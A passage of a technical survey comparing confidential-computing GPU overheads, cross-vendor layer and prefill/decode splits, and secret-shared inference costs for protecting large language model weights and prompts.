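| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not named | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0%; 17.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% |

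Software explains much of the range. The results below 8 per cent all come from engines with the fixes. Whether an engine has the fixes depends on its version. *EnclaveX* used version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, while Verma and Drean measured a slowdown of as little as 1 per cent with version 1.3.

The loss also depends on how much work the GPU does in each step. The 63 per cent loss in *EnclaveX* came from an 8-billion-weight model serving one short request at a time, and it fell to 35 per cent with 64 requests at a time. Speculative decoding, in which an engine predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, adds exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 per cent to about 70 per cent.

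Wang and colleagues found that their 30-billion-weight model lost more than their 7-billion one, and suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity. This seems to contradict the other studies, but the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion weights per token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, which uses all of its weights. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern, with losses of 25 to 28 per cent for mixtures of experts and 13 to 14 per cent for models that use every weight.

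Confidential mode can cause a larger percentage loss in performance on faster GPUs. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300 for the same kind of workload. The fixed delays were similar on both GPUs, but everything else took less time on the B300, so the delays made up a larger share of the total.

The H100 results can't show which of these causes applied, because Wang and colleagues did not profile the system. With protection, their Qwen model's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress, whereas without protection it kept rising up to 40 requests in progress and reached 1.01 a second. An operator that tests only at light load could miss this limit and buy too few GPUs.

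The lowest figures come from NVIDIA and Confidential.ai, whose commercial interests are a reason for caution. But Phala and Tinfoil also sell confidential computing, and they published large losses for unmodified software. The figures suggest that carefully configured systems can limit the loss to 1 to 3 per cent for long answers, and that a buyer who installs a standard engine should expect a larger loss.

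### Loading a model

Confidential mode slows bulk transfers between the processor and the GPU far more than it slows inference. On a B300, Yin and Wang saw the transfer rate fall from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads does not help. At 10 gigabytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take 100 seconds to reach one GPU. Eight GPUs that each load an eighth of the model could in theory finish in about 13 seconds.

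Loading software often falls far short of this. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which occupies about 63 gigabytes. They cut the time to 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepares several secure channels in advance and uses them in parallel.

The loading delay matters for a service that keeps switching models, but is negligible for one that loads a model once a day. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched between three models on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent.

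The same slow path affects a KV cache that an engine has moved to CPU memory to save space on the GPU. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, restoring the cache raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapped scheduling cut the wait to 413 milliseconds. Moving a cache to another server is even harder because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card.

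### AMD hosts, AMD GPUs and TPUs

Published measurements with AMD hosts cover older NVIDIA GPUs. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested an H100 with one request at a time. Confidential mode reduced performance by 6.9 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and 4.6 per cent for one with 14 billion. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* identifies the host in that test as an AMD EPYC processor with SEV-SNP.

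Confidential mode caused no measured slowdown in a 70-billion-parameter model, but that model produced only 2.5 tokens a second even without protection. Each token took about 400 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond or two would have been too small to notice.

Chrapek and colleagues, who also measured inference on CPUs alone, rented an H100 machine with an AMD host from Azure. Confidential mode reduced the performance of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts.

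These losses are lower than the 15.0 and 17.5 per cent on an H100 under Intel TDX, but they do not show that SEV-SNP is faster, because the studies used different models, loads and software versions. The older engines may also have had less overlap to lose. A fair test would run the same model, engine and GPU on both kinds of host, which none of these studies did.

Cloud companies already offer Blackwell GPUs on AMD hosts. Verda has confidential B200s and B300s, and Google Cloud has the RTX PRO 6000. There seems to be no published benchmark of these combinations. The overhead per command might be similar to that on Intel hosts, since the same NVIDIA driver and GPU firmware handle the commands. Bulk transfer speeds could differ more, because they depend partly on how fast the host processor encrypts data.

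The only statements about the speed of AMD's GPUs and Google's TPU 8tx come from the vendors themselves. An owner of a two-vendor system can estimate the speed of the NVIDIA half from published measurements, but would have to run its own tests on the other half.

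## Dividing layers or phases of a model between vendors

An owner with machines from two vendors can use both without secret sharing in three ways. Each machine can hold a full copy of the model. One can hold the early layers and the other the later layers. Or one can run prefill and send its KV cache to the other for decode. In each case, the weights on a machine are readable inside its protected environment, so an attacker who breaks either vendor's stack can read at least some of the weights.

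### What one broken stack reveals

With whole copies, an attacker who breaks either stack gets every weight, but only the prompts and answers that this stack handles.

Splitting prefill and decode between vendors protects the weights no better than running a whole copy of the model on each vendor's machine, because both phases use every layer and both machines need the full model. It protects users less, because every request passes through both stacks. The prefill machine reads the prompt, and the decode machine receives the KV cache computed from it. An attacker with both the cache and the weights could run the model from the cache and have it repeat the prompt. If each stack has the illustrative 9.75 per cent chance of failure used earlier, a prompt's chance of exposure is 9.75 per cent with whole copies and 18.5 per cent with this split.

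A layer split keeps some weights out of each stack. If stack A holds 57 of a model's 80 layers and stack B holds the other 23, a thief who breaks into B gets 29 per cent of the layers. The thief cannot run the model with those alone, but might be able to train replacements for the rest. This would be easier for a thief who is also a customer, because they could send chosen prompts and record the activations (the intermediate results) that reach B to collect examples of what A's layers compute.

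Users gain less from a layer split than the model owner does. The machine with the first layers has access to the whole conversation as tokens, because each new token has to return to the first layer before the model can produce the next. The other machine receives only activations, though it also has access to the answer if it holds the last layer. Activations are not readable text, but an attacker who knew the early layers could run guessed prompts through those layers and compare the results with the activations. An owner who trusts one vendor more could give that vendor's machine both the first and last layers and leave the middle layers to the other. The activations for each token would then cross between the vendors twice.

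With either kind of split, the two confidential virtual machines also have to check each other's attestation. If one of them accepts a relayed report, it will send the activations or the cache to an impostor.

### Balancing machines of unequal speed

Suppose machine A can serve 100 requests a second and machine B can serve 40. If each holds a full copy of the model, they can serve 140 together, provided the router sends A five requests for every two it sends B. If the router splits requests equally, the total is only 80, because B reaches its limit at 40 and A receives the same number as B.

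Kannan, Jayachandran and colleagues measured this effect in *Heterogeneous inference serving across three GPU vendors with llm-d*, using a cluster with GPUs from three unnamed vendors. Every GPU held a complete model with 8 billion weights. On 12 GPUs from two vendors, throughput levelled off at 10,000 to 11,000 tokens a second when each GPU received equal traffic. It reached 19,400 with llm-d, a router that takes each GPU's load into account.

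Better balancing explains only part of that gain. The test prompts all began with the same long text, and llm-d also sends requests preferentially to GPUs that already hold the cache for that text. With the same model, llm-d raised throughput by 25 to 79 per cent even in groups of GPUs from a single vendor. When the researchers added eight GPUs from the third vendor, llm-d's peak fell to 14,200 tokens a second, compared with 9,600 when traffic was split equally. The single router process ran out of processor time before the GPUs were full.

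A layer split can also approach 140 requests a second. Running the whole model takes A 10 milliseconds per request and B 25. If A holds a fraction *f* of the layers, it spends 10*f* milliseconds on each request and B spends 25(1 − *f*). They work on different requests at the same time, so the slower one limits throughput. With an even split, A takes 5 milliseconds and B takes 12.5, which allows 1,000 ÷ 12.5 = 80 requests a second.

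For machines that alone serve *a* and *b* requests a second, the throughput of a layer split is the smaller of

*a* / *f* and *b* / (1 − *f*).

Moving layers to A slows A and speeds up B, so the best split makes the two values equal. That happens at *f* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), where both equal *a* + *b*. Each machine therefore gets layers in proportion to its speed. Here A gets 100/140 of the layers, or 71 per cent. Each machine must hold whole layers, so the nearest split of an 80-layer model is 57 and 23, which gives 139 requests a second.

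If B holds more than 32 of the 80 layers, the pair serves fewer requests than A would alone. Even with a balanced split, each request takes about 14 milliseconds of processing, compared with 10 on the faster machine alone.

Memory can rule out the balanced split. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.75 gigabytes per layer. If A computes each layer as fast as before but has room for only 80 gigabytes, it can hold 45 layers. B must hold the other 35, and throughput falls to 91 requests a second. The KV cache also uses this memory. Sixteen open conversations of 32,768 tokens each would add about 2.1 gigabytes per layer, so A could hold only 20 layers and the pair would serve 53 requests a second.

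Delay on the link slows every token but need not reduce throughput much. If each machine takes 20 milliseconds for its share of a decode step and each crossing takes 1 millisecond, a batch of users needs 42 milliseconds to pass through A, cross to B, pass through B and return to A with its new tokens. With two batches in progress, each machine works for 40 of every 42 milliseconds, a loss of about 5 per cent. A third batch could fill the idle time, but splitting the same users into smaller batches means each read of the weights serves fewer users.

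When the machines split prefill and decode, the owner cannot freely choose each machine's share of the work, because the workload determines how long each phase takes. If B takes 2.5 times as long as A at both phases and each phase is half the work, A spends 5 milliseconds on prefill and B spends 12.5 on decode. The pair again serves 80 requests a second.

Splitting by phase gives a much better result when the machines have different strengths. Suppose A takes 5 milliseconds for each phase, while B takes 20 for prefill and 5 for decode. Alone, they still serve 100 and 40 requests a second. If A runs every prefill and B runs every decode, each spends 5 milliseconds per request, and the pair serves 200 requests a second. The pair could not reach that rate by each running a whole copy of the model, or by splitting the layers to balance these overall speeds.

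### How much data crosses between vendors

An example model has 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each token passes between layers as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has 8 KV heads, and for each token, every head caches a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Each number takes 2 bytes.

- **At a layer boundary**, each token needs 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB.
- **In the KV cache**, each token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.

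Handing over the cache therefore moves 20 times as much data per prompt token as crossing one layer boundary does. The table gives the transfer times for a 32,768-token prompt.

| Data | At 50 GB/s | At 10 GB/s | At 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one boundary, 0.54 GB | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 0.15 s |
| KV cache, 10.7 GB | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | 3.1 s |

A layer split then sends another 16 KB for each token of the answer, whereas the prefill machine sends nothing more once the cache has arrived.

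Some conversations are much longer than this. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions of AI coding agents. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the median session's cache would peak at 22.6 gigabytes, and one in ten would exceed 73.9 gigabytes. Sending caches of those sizes at 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.3 and 7.4 seconds.

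At each step of an agent's work, the prefill machine could send the decode machine only the cache entries for new tokens. The median step added 875 tokens to about 119,000 already in the cache, and the entries for 875 tokens take up 0.29 gigabytes. But both machines would have to keep the conversation's cache, and the decode machine would have to send back the entries for tokens it had generated, because prefill of new tokens also has to read the older entries.

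Tensor parallelism would be a poor way to divide a model between vendors because it typically needs two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token for this model. Jiang and colleagues tested it on eight accelerators from the chip company Tenstorrent. Over fast links, the eight chips completed a decode step for eight users 5.9 times as fast as one chip. When they imitated ordinary network connections on the same chips, the speedup fell to 2.4 times and communication took up 63 per cent of the step's time.

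The three practical arrangements compare as follows for machines that alone serve 100 and 40 requests a second.

| Arrangement | Weights that one break reveals | Requests that one break exposes | Requests per second | Sent between vendors for a 32,768-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copies | All | Those sent to the broken stack | 140 | Nothing |
| Layers, 57 and 23 | 71% or 29% of the layers | All, though one stack may see only activations and answers | 139 | 0.54 GB |
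| Prefill and decode | All | All | 80 or 200 in the cases above | 10.7 GB |

### Why confidential mode takes the slower route

In an ordinary cluster, remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards move the cache straight from one GPU's memory to another's. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks these transfers on their Blackwell system.

The host controls the network card, so the GPU's firewall has to block the card too. The card also has none of the keys that the GPU shares with its driver. The cache has to pass through both processors instead.

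1. The sending GPU encrypts the cache and places it in a bounce buffer.
2. The sender's confidential virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network.
3. The receiver's virtual machine decrypts it and passes it to its own accelerator by whatever protected method that vendor uses.

The virtual machines on this system also cannot use pinned memory, which stays at a fixed physical address so that devices can copy to and from it quickly. RDMA software normally relies on pinned memory when data has to pass through the processor.

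Asad and Grunseid give two different speeds for the encrypted path between processor and GPU and do not explain the difference. In their tests of transfer size and thread count, the path carried about 10 gigabytes a second, which is plausible for a single processor core that can encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes a second. Elsewhere they report 3.5 gigabytes a second into the GPU, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. Yin and Wang report 11 gigabytes a second on a B300, which supports the 10-gigabyte figure, but the discrepancy is a reason for owners planning to move caches to measure the path on their own systems.

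Splitting the cache across several GPUs speeds up encryption. If eight GPUs each hold the cache for one of the model's eight KV heads, each encrypts an eighth of the data. At 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, they could finish in 0.13 seconds. The network might then become the limit, since a link of 100 gigabits a second takes at least 0.86 seconds to transfer 10.7 gigabytes.

A layer split suits this route better. During decode, the activations for 64 users come to about 1 MB per step, which the encrypted path carried in roughly 0.15 milliseconds. The 64 KB for four users took about 0.035 milliseconds, because set-up time dominates small transfers. Even with one such copy at each end, the delay is short compared with a 20-millisecond decode step.

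TDISP support in both the GPU and the network card would allow direct transfers inside the protected environment, but Asad and Grunseid's system lacked the necessary hardware and drivers.

### Measured systems with mixed hardware

Research on dividing a model among unequal accelerators began with GPUs from one vendor. The early systems HexGen and Helix planned how to place parts of a model on machines with different speeds and memory. HexGen-2 also split prefill from decode, but its tests used four kinds of NVIDIA GPU.

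*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test that names both vendors, though it covers training. The test connected a server with eight NVIDIA H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs and divided each model's layers between them. Llama-8B, with 17 layers on NVIDIA and 15 on AMD, reached 98.2 per cent of the throughput of the NVIDIA server alone. Qwen2-7B, with 16 layers on NVIDIA and 12 on AMD, reached 94.4 per cent. The mixed system had twice as many GPUs as the NVIDIA server, so these figures make sense only as comparisons of throughput per GPU.

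The results fit the balancing rule. According to the paper, the mixed system was 0.9 and 2.3 per cent faster than AMD's server alone, so AMD's server ran at about 97 and 92 per cent of NVIDIA's speed. With equal numbers of GPUs, the ideal speed per GPU in the mixed system is the average of the two vendors' speeds, or 98.7 and 96.1 per cent of NVIDIA's. The mixed system therefore lost less than two percentage points to communication and uneven layers.

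Machines this similar are an easy test, though, and training does not have to finish one token before starting the next. Hu and colleagues warn that a bad split can perform worse than the slowest server alone. This is consistent with the 100-and-40 example, where an even split gives 80 requests a second, or 40 per machine, and putting most of the layers on B gives less.

Published serving experiments have mostly split prefill from decode. In *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPUs from two unnamed vendors, running prefill on the GPU with faster arithmetic and decode on the GPU with more memory. In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) paired an NVIDIA A800 with another company's accelerator.

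Two more papers combined NVIDIA's A100 with Tenstorrent chips, which use cheaper, slower memory. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned prefill to the Tenstorrent chips, while *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigned them decode.

| Study | Prefill | Decode | Compared with | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPU with 32 GB | Another vendor's GPU with 80 GB | Both phases on the 80 GB GPU | 17% and 30% higher |
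| Wang and colleagues (*HetCCL*) | A800 and an unnamed chip, one for each phase | See left | Two A800s | 33% lower |
| Wei and colleagues | Four Tenstorrent p150s | One A100 | Two A100s | About half for a 4-billion-weight model; 2.3, 3.2 and 1.85 times as high for 8, 14 and 32 billion |
| Park and colleagues | Four A100s | Four Tenstorrent p150s | Eight A100s | 0.5% lower for chat; 7.9% lower for summaries |

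Wei and colleagues count only requests that meet their limits on waiting time, and Park and colleagues measure throughput at the point where 90 per cent of requests meet such limits. Chen and colleagues seem to compare two GPUs with one. If so, a gain of 30 per cent would be less than running a full copy of the model on each GPU could provide. Their paper describes a physical test platform but also refers to simulation results, so its figures deserve some caution.

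The measurements in the two Tenstorrent studies agree fairly well, although the studies seem contradictory because they use the same kind of chip for opposite jobs. In prefill, Park and colleagues found four p150s 2.5 times slower than four A100s, while Wei and colleagues found four p150s up to 1.38 times as fast as a single A100. Both results imply that one p150 does roughly 35 to 40 per cent of an A100's prefill work. Wei and colleagues could afford four p150s because they put the price of each at a twelfth of an A100's.

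In Park and colleagues' test, the gap narrowed to 1.16 times in decode, which is why their mixed system lost so little speed. As in the 200-request example, the advantage came from giving each machine the phase at which it was comparatively better.

An owner who wants to combine NVIDIA and AMD specifically has less evidence to rely on. According to the AI Infra Summit conference listing *LLM Serving Framework for Heterogeneous Accelerator Data Centers* (2026), the company Moreh offers software that manages both and can divide serving across vendors, but the listing gives no throughput figures.

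### When the cache has to pass through the processor

Park and colleagues' comparison of transfer routes is directly relevant to confidential mode. Their all-NVIDIA system handled 0.65 chat requests a second within its waiting-time targets when transfers were direct, but 38 per cent fewer (0.40) when the cache went through the processors' memory. The mixed system could not meet the targets by that route at any request rate they tried. None of these transfers used the extra encryption that confidential mode adds.

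The route through the processor can work, though, and Wei and colleagues used it in their successful system. They wrote a program that pushed data from the Tenstorrent chips to the processor's memory at 6.7 gigabytes a second, about seven times the standard speed. They also sent each layer's cache as soon as prefill had finished that layer, so most of the cache had arrived by the end of prefill.

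The same overlap could help a confidential system. Prefill takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 32,768-token prompt needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations on a 70-billion-weight model. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 4.6 seconds and produce cache at about 2.3 gigabytes a second. An encrypted path of 3.5 gigabytes a second could keep up. A GPU twice as fast would need a path of about 4.7 gigabytes a second, so the unexplained gap between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second could determine whether the transfer stays hidden behind the computation.

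This estimate leaves out the attention calculation, which lengthens prefill. It also assumes that copying and computing overlap, which would require separate copy threads in confidential mode.

### Number formats, kernels and communication libraries

Each vendor's chips run fastest with their own compact number formats. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use a 4-bit format called NVFP4, AMD's engine for the MI355X uses MXFP4, and Tenstorrent's chips use BFP8, in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. If a request passes through two vendors' machines, software has to convert the data sent between them. Running a whole copy of the model on each vendor's machines avoids this conversion, although the owner may have to prepare a separate version of the weights for each vendor.

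Wei and colleagues had to convert Tenstorrent's 8-bit cache to the 16-bit numbers their A100 used. They sent the 8-bit data unchanged and converted it inside the attention program on the A100, because converting before the transfer would have doubled the traffic and converting in a separate pass afterwards would have taken memory bandwidth from decode. Converting this way took about 1.5 milliseconds per request, compared with 72 for a simple conversion, and reduced decode throughput by less than 1 per cent.

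They report no measurable loss of quality, but their tests could have missed a small one. On one set of competition mathematics problems, their mixed-format version of Qwen3-8B scored 66.7 and the 16-bit version scored 67.8. The version that ran entirely in the 8-bit format scored 75.3, although it should have been the least accurate. A difference that large in the wrong direction suggests that chance considerably affected the scores.

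Vendors also arrange data in memory differently: NVIDIA's attention programs require the cache in rows, while Tenstorrent divides it into tiles and spreads them over separate memory channels. When Park and colleagues placed incoming data in one ordinary buffer, it filled one of the eight channels and the system ran out of memory. Sending each small piece straight to its final place would have taken about 80,000 transfers for the cache of only 64 tokens. They solved this by regrouping the data on the NVIDIA GPU and using one buffer for each channel.

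Each model also needs kernels, the programs that run on the chips, for both vendors' hardware. AMD supplies a kernel library, AITER, for operations such as attention and matrix multiplication. Tenstorrent's software supported each model only on a particular type and number of chips, which limited Park and colleagues to one model. Kannan and colleagues could not run a second model on one vendor's GPUs because the model required version 0.15 of the vLLM engine and the vendor's software used 0.16.

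Communication libraries cause the most trouble when machines have to sum their results. NVIDIA's NCCL and AMD's RCCL offer similar functions, but each relies on programs written for its own vendor's GPUs, so the two cannot exchange data directly. In both *HetCCL* and the work of Hu and colleagues, each vendor's library handles traffic within its own group of GPUs. The processors arrange transfers between the groups, while the data moves directly between GPU memories.

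Wang and colleagues tested *HetCCL* on several pairs of vendors. It reached 86 to 98 per cent of the bandwidth of the slower vendor's own library when machines only gathered data from one another, but at most 71 per cent when they also had to add the data together, as tensor parallelism requires. Passing data between layers needs only a simple transfer from one machine to the next, so Hu and colleagues split the model between vendors only at a layer boundary. Their training runs still often hung during development.

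### Applying the results to confidential mode

None of these mixed-vendor experiments ran in confidential mode, and most of them could not have. The A100 and A800 are older than Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with such a mode. AMD's MI325X belongs to a family that AMD describes as outside the confidential domain. Asad and Grunseid used confidential mode but did not measure a split between prefill and decode.

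The best mixed-vendor results relied on direct transfers, which would also be unavailable on the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Hu and colleagues first built a version that sent activations through the processors and found it much slower than direct transfers. A layer split would probably still slow down less than a cache transfer, because it moves a twentieth as much data for each prompt.

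Confidential mode can also unbalance a split by slowing the two machines unequally. Suppose A is an NVIDIA system that loses 3 per cent of its speed, which is possible with well-configured software, and now serves 97 requests a second alone. If B also loses 3 per cent, the 57-and-23 split still serves 135. If B loses 30 per cent, the split serves only 97, the same as A alone. Moving five layers from B to A would raise the total to 124, but the owner would have to measure B's speed in confidential mode to find this better split.

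## Secret-shared inference on unequal machines

Every division described so far leaves at least some of the weights readable on one machine. Secret sharing avoids this by having the owner split each weight matrix *W* into a random matrix *W₁* and the remainder, *W₂* = *W* − *W₁*. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, just as the earlier example kept only the last digit of a sum. Machine A stores *W₁* and machine B stores *W₂*, so an attacker has to break both vendors' stacks to learn even a single weight.

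Secret sharing greatly reduces throughput. Two machines that serve 140 requests a second with whole copies of the model can serve at most 20 with secret sharing, and real systems are far slower than that limit.

### Why sharing the weights alone fails

Secret-sharing the weights but leaving the activations readable would take less computation, but it would not protect the weights. Machine A would compute *xW₁*, machine B would compute *xW₂*, and they would add the results to get *xW*. An attacker on either machine would then have the layer's full input and output, and could work out *W* with ordinary algebra.

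An attacker can find a single weight from one input and its output. If the input is 3 and the output is 21, the weight is 7. If *x* contains *n* numbers, each column of *W* has *n* unknown weights, and each input gives one equation per column, so the attacker can solve for the whole matrix after about *n* independent inputs. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, *x* has 8,192 numbers between layers. Each token in a prompt supplies one input, so a single prompt of a little over 8,192 tokens might be enough. The attacker would need to break only A to recover the weights.

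Some designs try to hide the activations with less overhead by shuffling them. *PermLLM* (2024) secret-shares the matrix products but runs the nonlinear steps on readable numbers in a random order. It produces a token about every 3 seconds from a 6-billion-weight model over a wide-area network. But *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports severe attacks on designs of this general kind, including one that recovered weights despite shuffling. An owner who wants full protection therefore has to secret-share the activations as well.

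### Multiplying two shared values

Suppose A holds *x₁* and *W₁*, and B holds *x₂* and *W₂*. The product they need is

*xW* = *x₁W₁* + *x₁W₂* + *x₂W₁* + *x₂W₂*.

A can compute the first term and B the last. Each middle term combines a piece from A with a piece from B, and sending either piece to the other side would reveal a secret.

The problem disappears if the weights are public, because each machine can multiply its piece of *x* by the whole of *W*. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) uses this shortcut. The shortcut suits a user who wants to hide data while using an open model, but not an owner who wants to hide the model.

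The usual method for secret weights is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random values *r* and *s* and their product *t*. A trusted dealer prepares the triple before the request arrives and gives each machine one piece of each value. The machines use *r* to mask the input and *s* to mask the weight. The table shows an example that keeps only the last digit of each number.

| Value | A's piece | B's piece | Sum (last digit) |
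|---|---|---|---|
| Input *x* | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Weight *w* | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Random *r* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Random *s* | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Product *t* = *rs* | 2 | 3 | 5 |

1. Each machine subtracts its piece of *r* from its piece of *x*. A gets 5 and B gets 6. They exchange these results and add them, which gives *d* = *x* − *r* = 1.
2. They do the same with *w* and *s*. A gets 0 and B gets 2, so *e* = *w* − *s* = 2.
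3. A computes *t₁* + *ds₁* + *r₁e* + *de* = 2 + 9 + 2 + 2 = 15 and keeps the 5.
4. B computes *t₂* + *ds₂* + *r₂e* = 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 and keeps the 3.

The two pieces add up to 8, which is the last digit of 4 × 7 = 28. The method works because *x* = *d* + *r* and *w* = *e* + *s*, so *xw* = *de* + *ds* + *re* + *rs*. The machines reveal only *d* and *e*, which look random because of the random masks. The same steps work for matrices, which are written with capital letters.

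Each input needs a new mask, because if two requests used the same *r*, subtracting one *d* from the other would reveal the difference between the two inputs. The weights stay the same between requests, so *CryptGNN* (2025) keeps one mask for them and changes only the input's mask and the matching product. The machines therefore exchange *E*, the masked weights, only once.

### The ceiling for unequal machines

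Secret sharing requires two matrix products per layer on each machine, instead of the usual one. B computes *DS₂* and *R₂E*. A also has to add *DE*, but it can store *S₁* + *E* in advance and compute *D*(*S₁* + *E*) in one product.

Machine A, which serves 100 requests a second on its own, can therefore serve at most 50, and machine B drops from 40 to 20. Both machines must process every request, so together they can serve at most 20 a second, before accounting for communication overhead. A is then idle 60 per cent of the time, but it cannot take over any of B's work because it would need B's pieces of the weights.

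The owner could instead buy more of the slower machines. With two and a half times as many, the ceiling would rise to 50 requests a second. The same hardware could serve 200 by running whole copies of the model, so secret sharing would lose three quarters of the throughput even if the vendors' machines were perfectly matched.

The ceiling of 20 also assumes that the chips multiply 64-bit whole numbers as fast as the smaller numbers they normally use. Using the schoolbook method, a chip built for 8-bit arithmetic needs 36 small multiplications to get the last 64 bits of one such product. At that rate, B would serve about 0.6 requests a second.

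Decode depends more on memory speed. At each step, each machine reads two matrices of 8-byte numbers, or 16 bytes per weight, compared with one byte per weight for an ordinary 8-bit model. If memory speed were the only limit, B would fall from 40 requests a second to 2.5. Each machine's share of a 70-billion-weight model would also take up 1.12 terabytes instead of 70 gigabytes, nearly filling the memory of four Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

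If the weight masks are fixed, the product *R₂E* does not depend on the request, so B could compute it in advance for many tokens at once and read *E* only once for all of them. This would halve the memory traffic while a user is waiting. It would not raise the ceiling of 20 on a busy service, because the machine still has to do the arithmetic at some point.

Mixtures of experts add further overhead. The choice of experts depends on the prompt, so fetching only the chosen ones would reveal something about it. Running every expert would hide the choice, but a model that normally uses 40 billion of its trillion weights per token would then need 25 times as much computation. Specialised protocols can reduce the extra computation, though the largest mixture of experts that Das and colleagues describe has only 16.4 billion weights.

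Whole-number arithmetic gives identical results on every vendor's chips, so machines with different hardware can exchange data without converting between number formats.

### Rounding, softmax and other extra messages

The protocol represents fractions as whole numbers, for example by multiplying each one by 2¹². The product of two such numbers is too large by a factor of 2¹², so the machines must scale the result down after every matrix product. Letting each machine round its own piece would add little work, but *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shortcut because other researchers have shown it to be insecure. Many activation functions check whether a number is negative, which also depends on both pieces.

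Sigma handles these steps with function secret sharing. The machines add a random mask to the hidden number and reveal the sum. For each hidden number, the dealer has already given each machine a key that encodes one piece of the required function, adjusted for the mask. Each machine applies its key to the masked number and gets one piece of the answer. Each key also works only once.

Some steps need many rounds of messages. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, starts by finding the largest score. In Sigma, this takes 14 rounds for 128 scores. An 80-layer model would need 1,120 rounds for this step alone in each pass. Those rounds would take 0.06 seconds with Sigma's network delay of 0.05 milliseconds, but 4.5 seconds with a delay of 4 milliseconds, which is plausible between two clouds.

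### Measured speeds

Gupta and colleagues connected two servers, each with one NVIDIA A6000 GPU, over a local network running at 9.4 gigabits per second. A single pass over 128 tokens required 23 seconds and 12 gigabytes of traffic between the servers for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and 38 seconds and 19 gigabytes for the 13-billion-weight version. Accuracy on a word-prediction test stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary models' accuracy.

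Sigma uses Beaver-type matrix products like those above, and represents the numbers in its Llama models with 48 bits. Tightly packed, two matrices of such numbers would take 12 bytes per weight, so the estimate of 16 is reasonable for numbers stored in standard 64-bit form. The results rest on several assumptions:

- A trusted dealer prepares the keys, and the reported times exclude this work.
- An attacker controls at most one of the two parties.
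- That attacker studies the messages but still follows the protocol.
- One party supplies the model, whereas an owner using two untrusted clouds would have to hide it from both.

In the 7-billion-weight test, activation functions, softmax and normalisation took only about 5.2 of the 23 seconds, although researchers often describe these nonlinear steps as the main bottleneck. Most of the remaining time went to matrix products, the rounding after them, and moving keys and messages. Faster softmax alone would therefore not make large models practical.

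*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports newer results with one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU for each party. The system combines several of the nonlinear steps. With 64 tokens, it ran LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds, compared with 10.9 seconds for Sigma on the same hardware.

| System | Model | Tokens in the pass | Parties | Time to the next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 128 | Two, plus a dealer | 23 s |
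| Gupta and colleagues | Llama2-13B | 128 | Two, plus a dealer | 38 s |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 64 | Two, plus a dealer | 8.9 s |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | Two, plus a dealer | 10.6 s |

The FuseFSS figures may be too low for an owner who keeps the model secret, because Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. Distance between the machines would also add time. They measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base, the smaller model, but project 3.4 seconds on a local network with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds and 9.9 seconds on a wide-area network.

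Keeping a secret-shared KV cache reduces the work for later tokens, but probably doesn't reduce the time much. FuseFSS took 5.6 seconds for 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds for 64. A straight line through those two points gives about 4.5 seconds for a single token.

Confidential mode would make the keys a bottleneck. FuseFSS used 134 gigabytes of one-time keys for its 64-token pass on LLaMA-7B and streamed them from the host's memory. The encrypted path to a Blackwell GPU carries roughly 10 gigabytes a second, so moving the keys would take about 13 seconds, longer than the whole pass took in the test.

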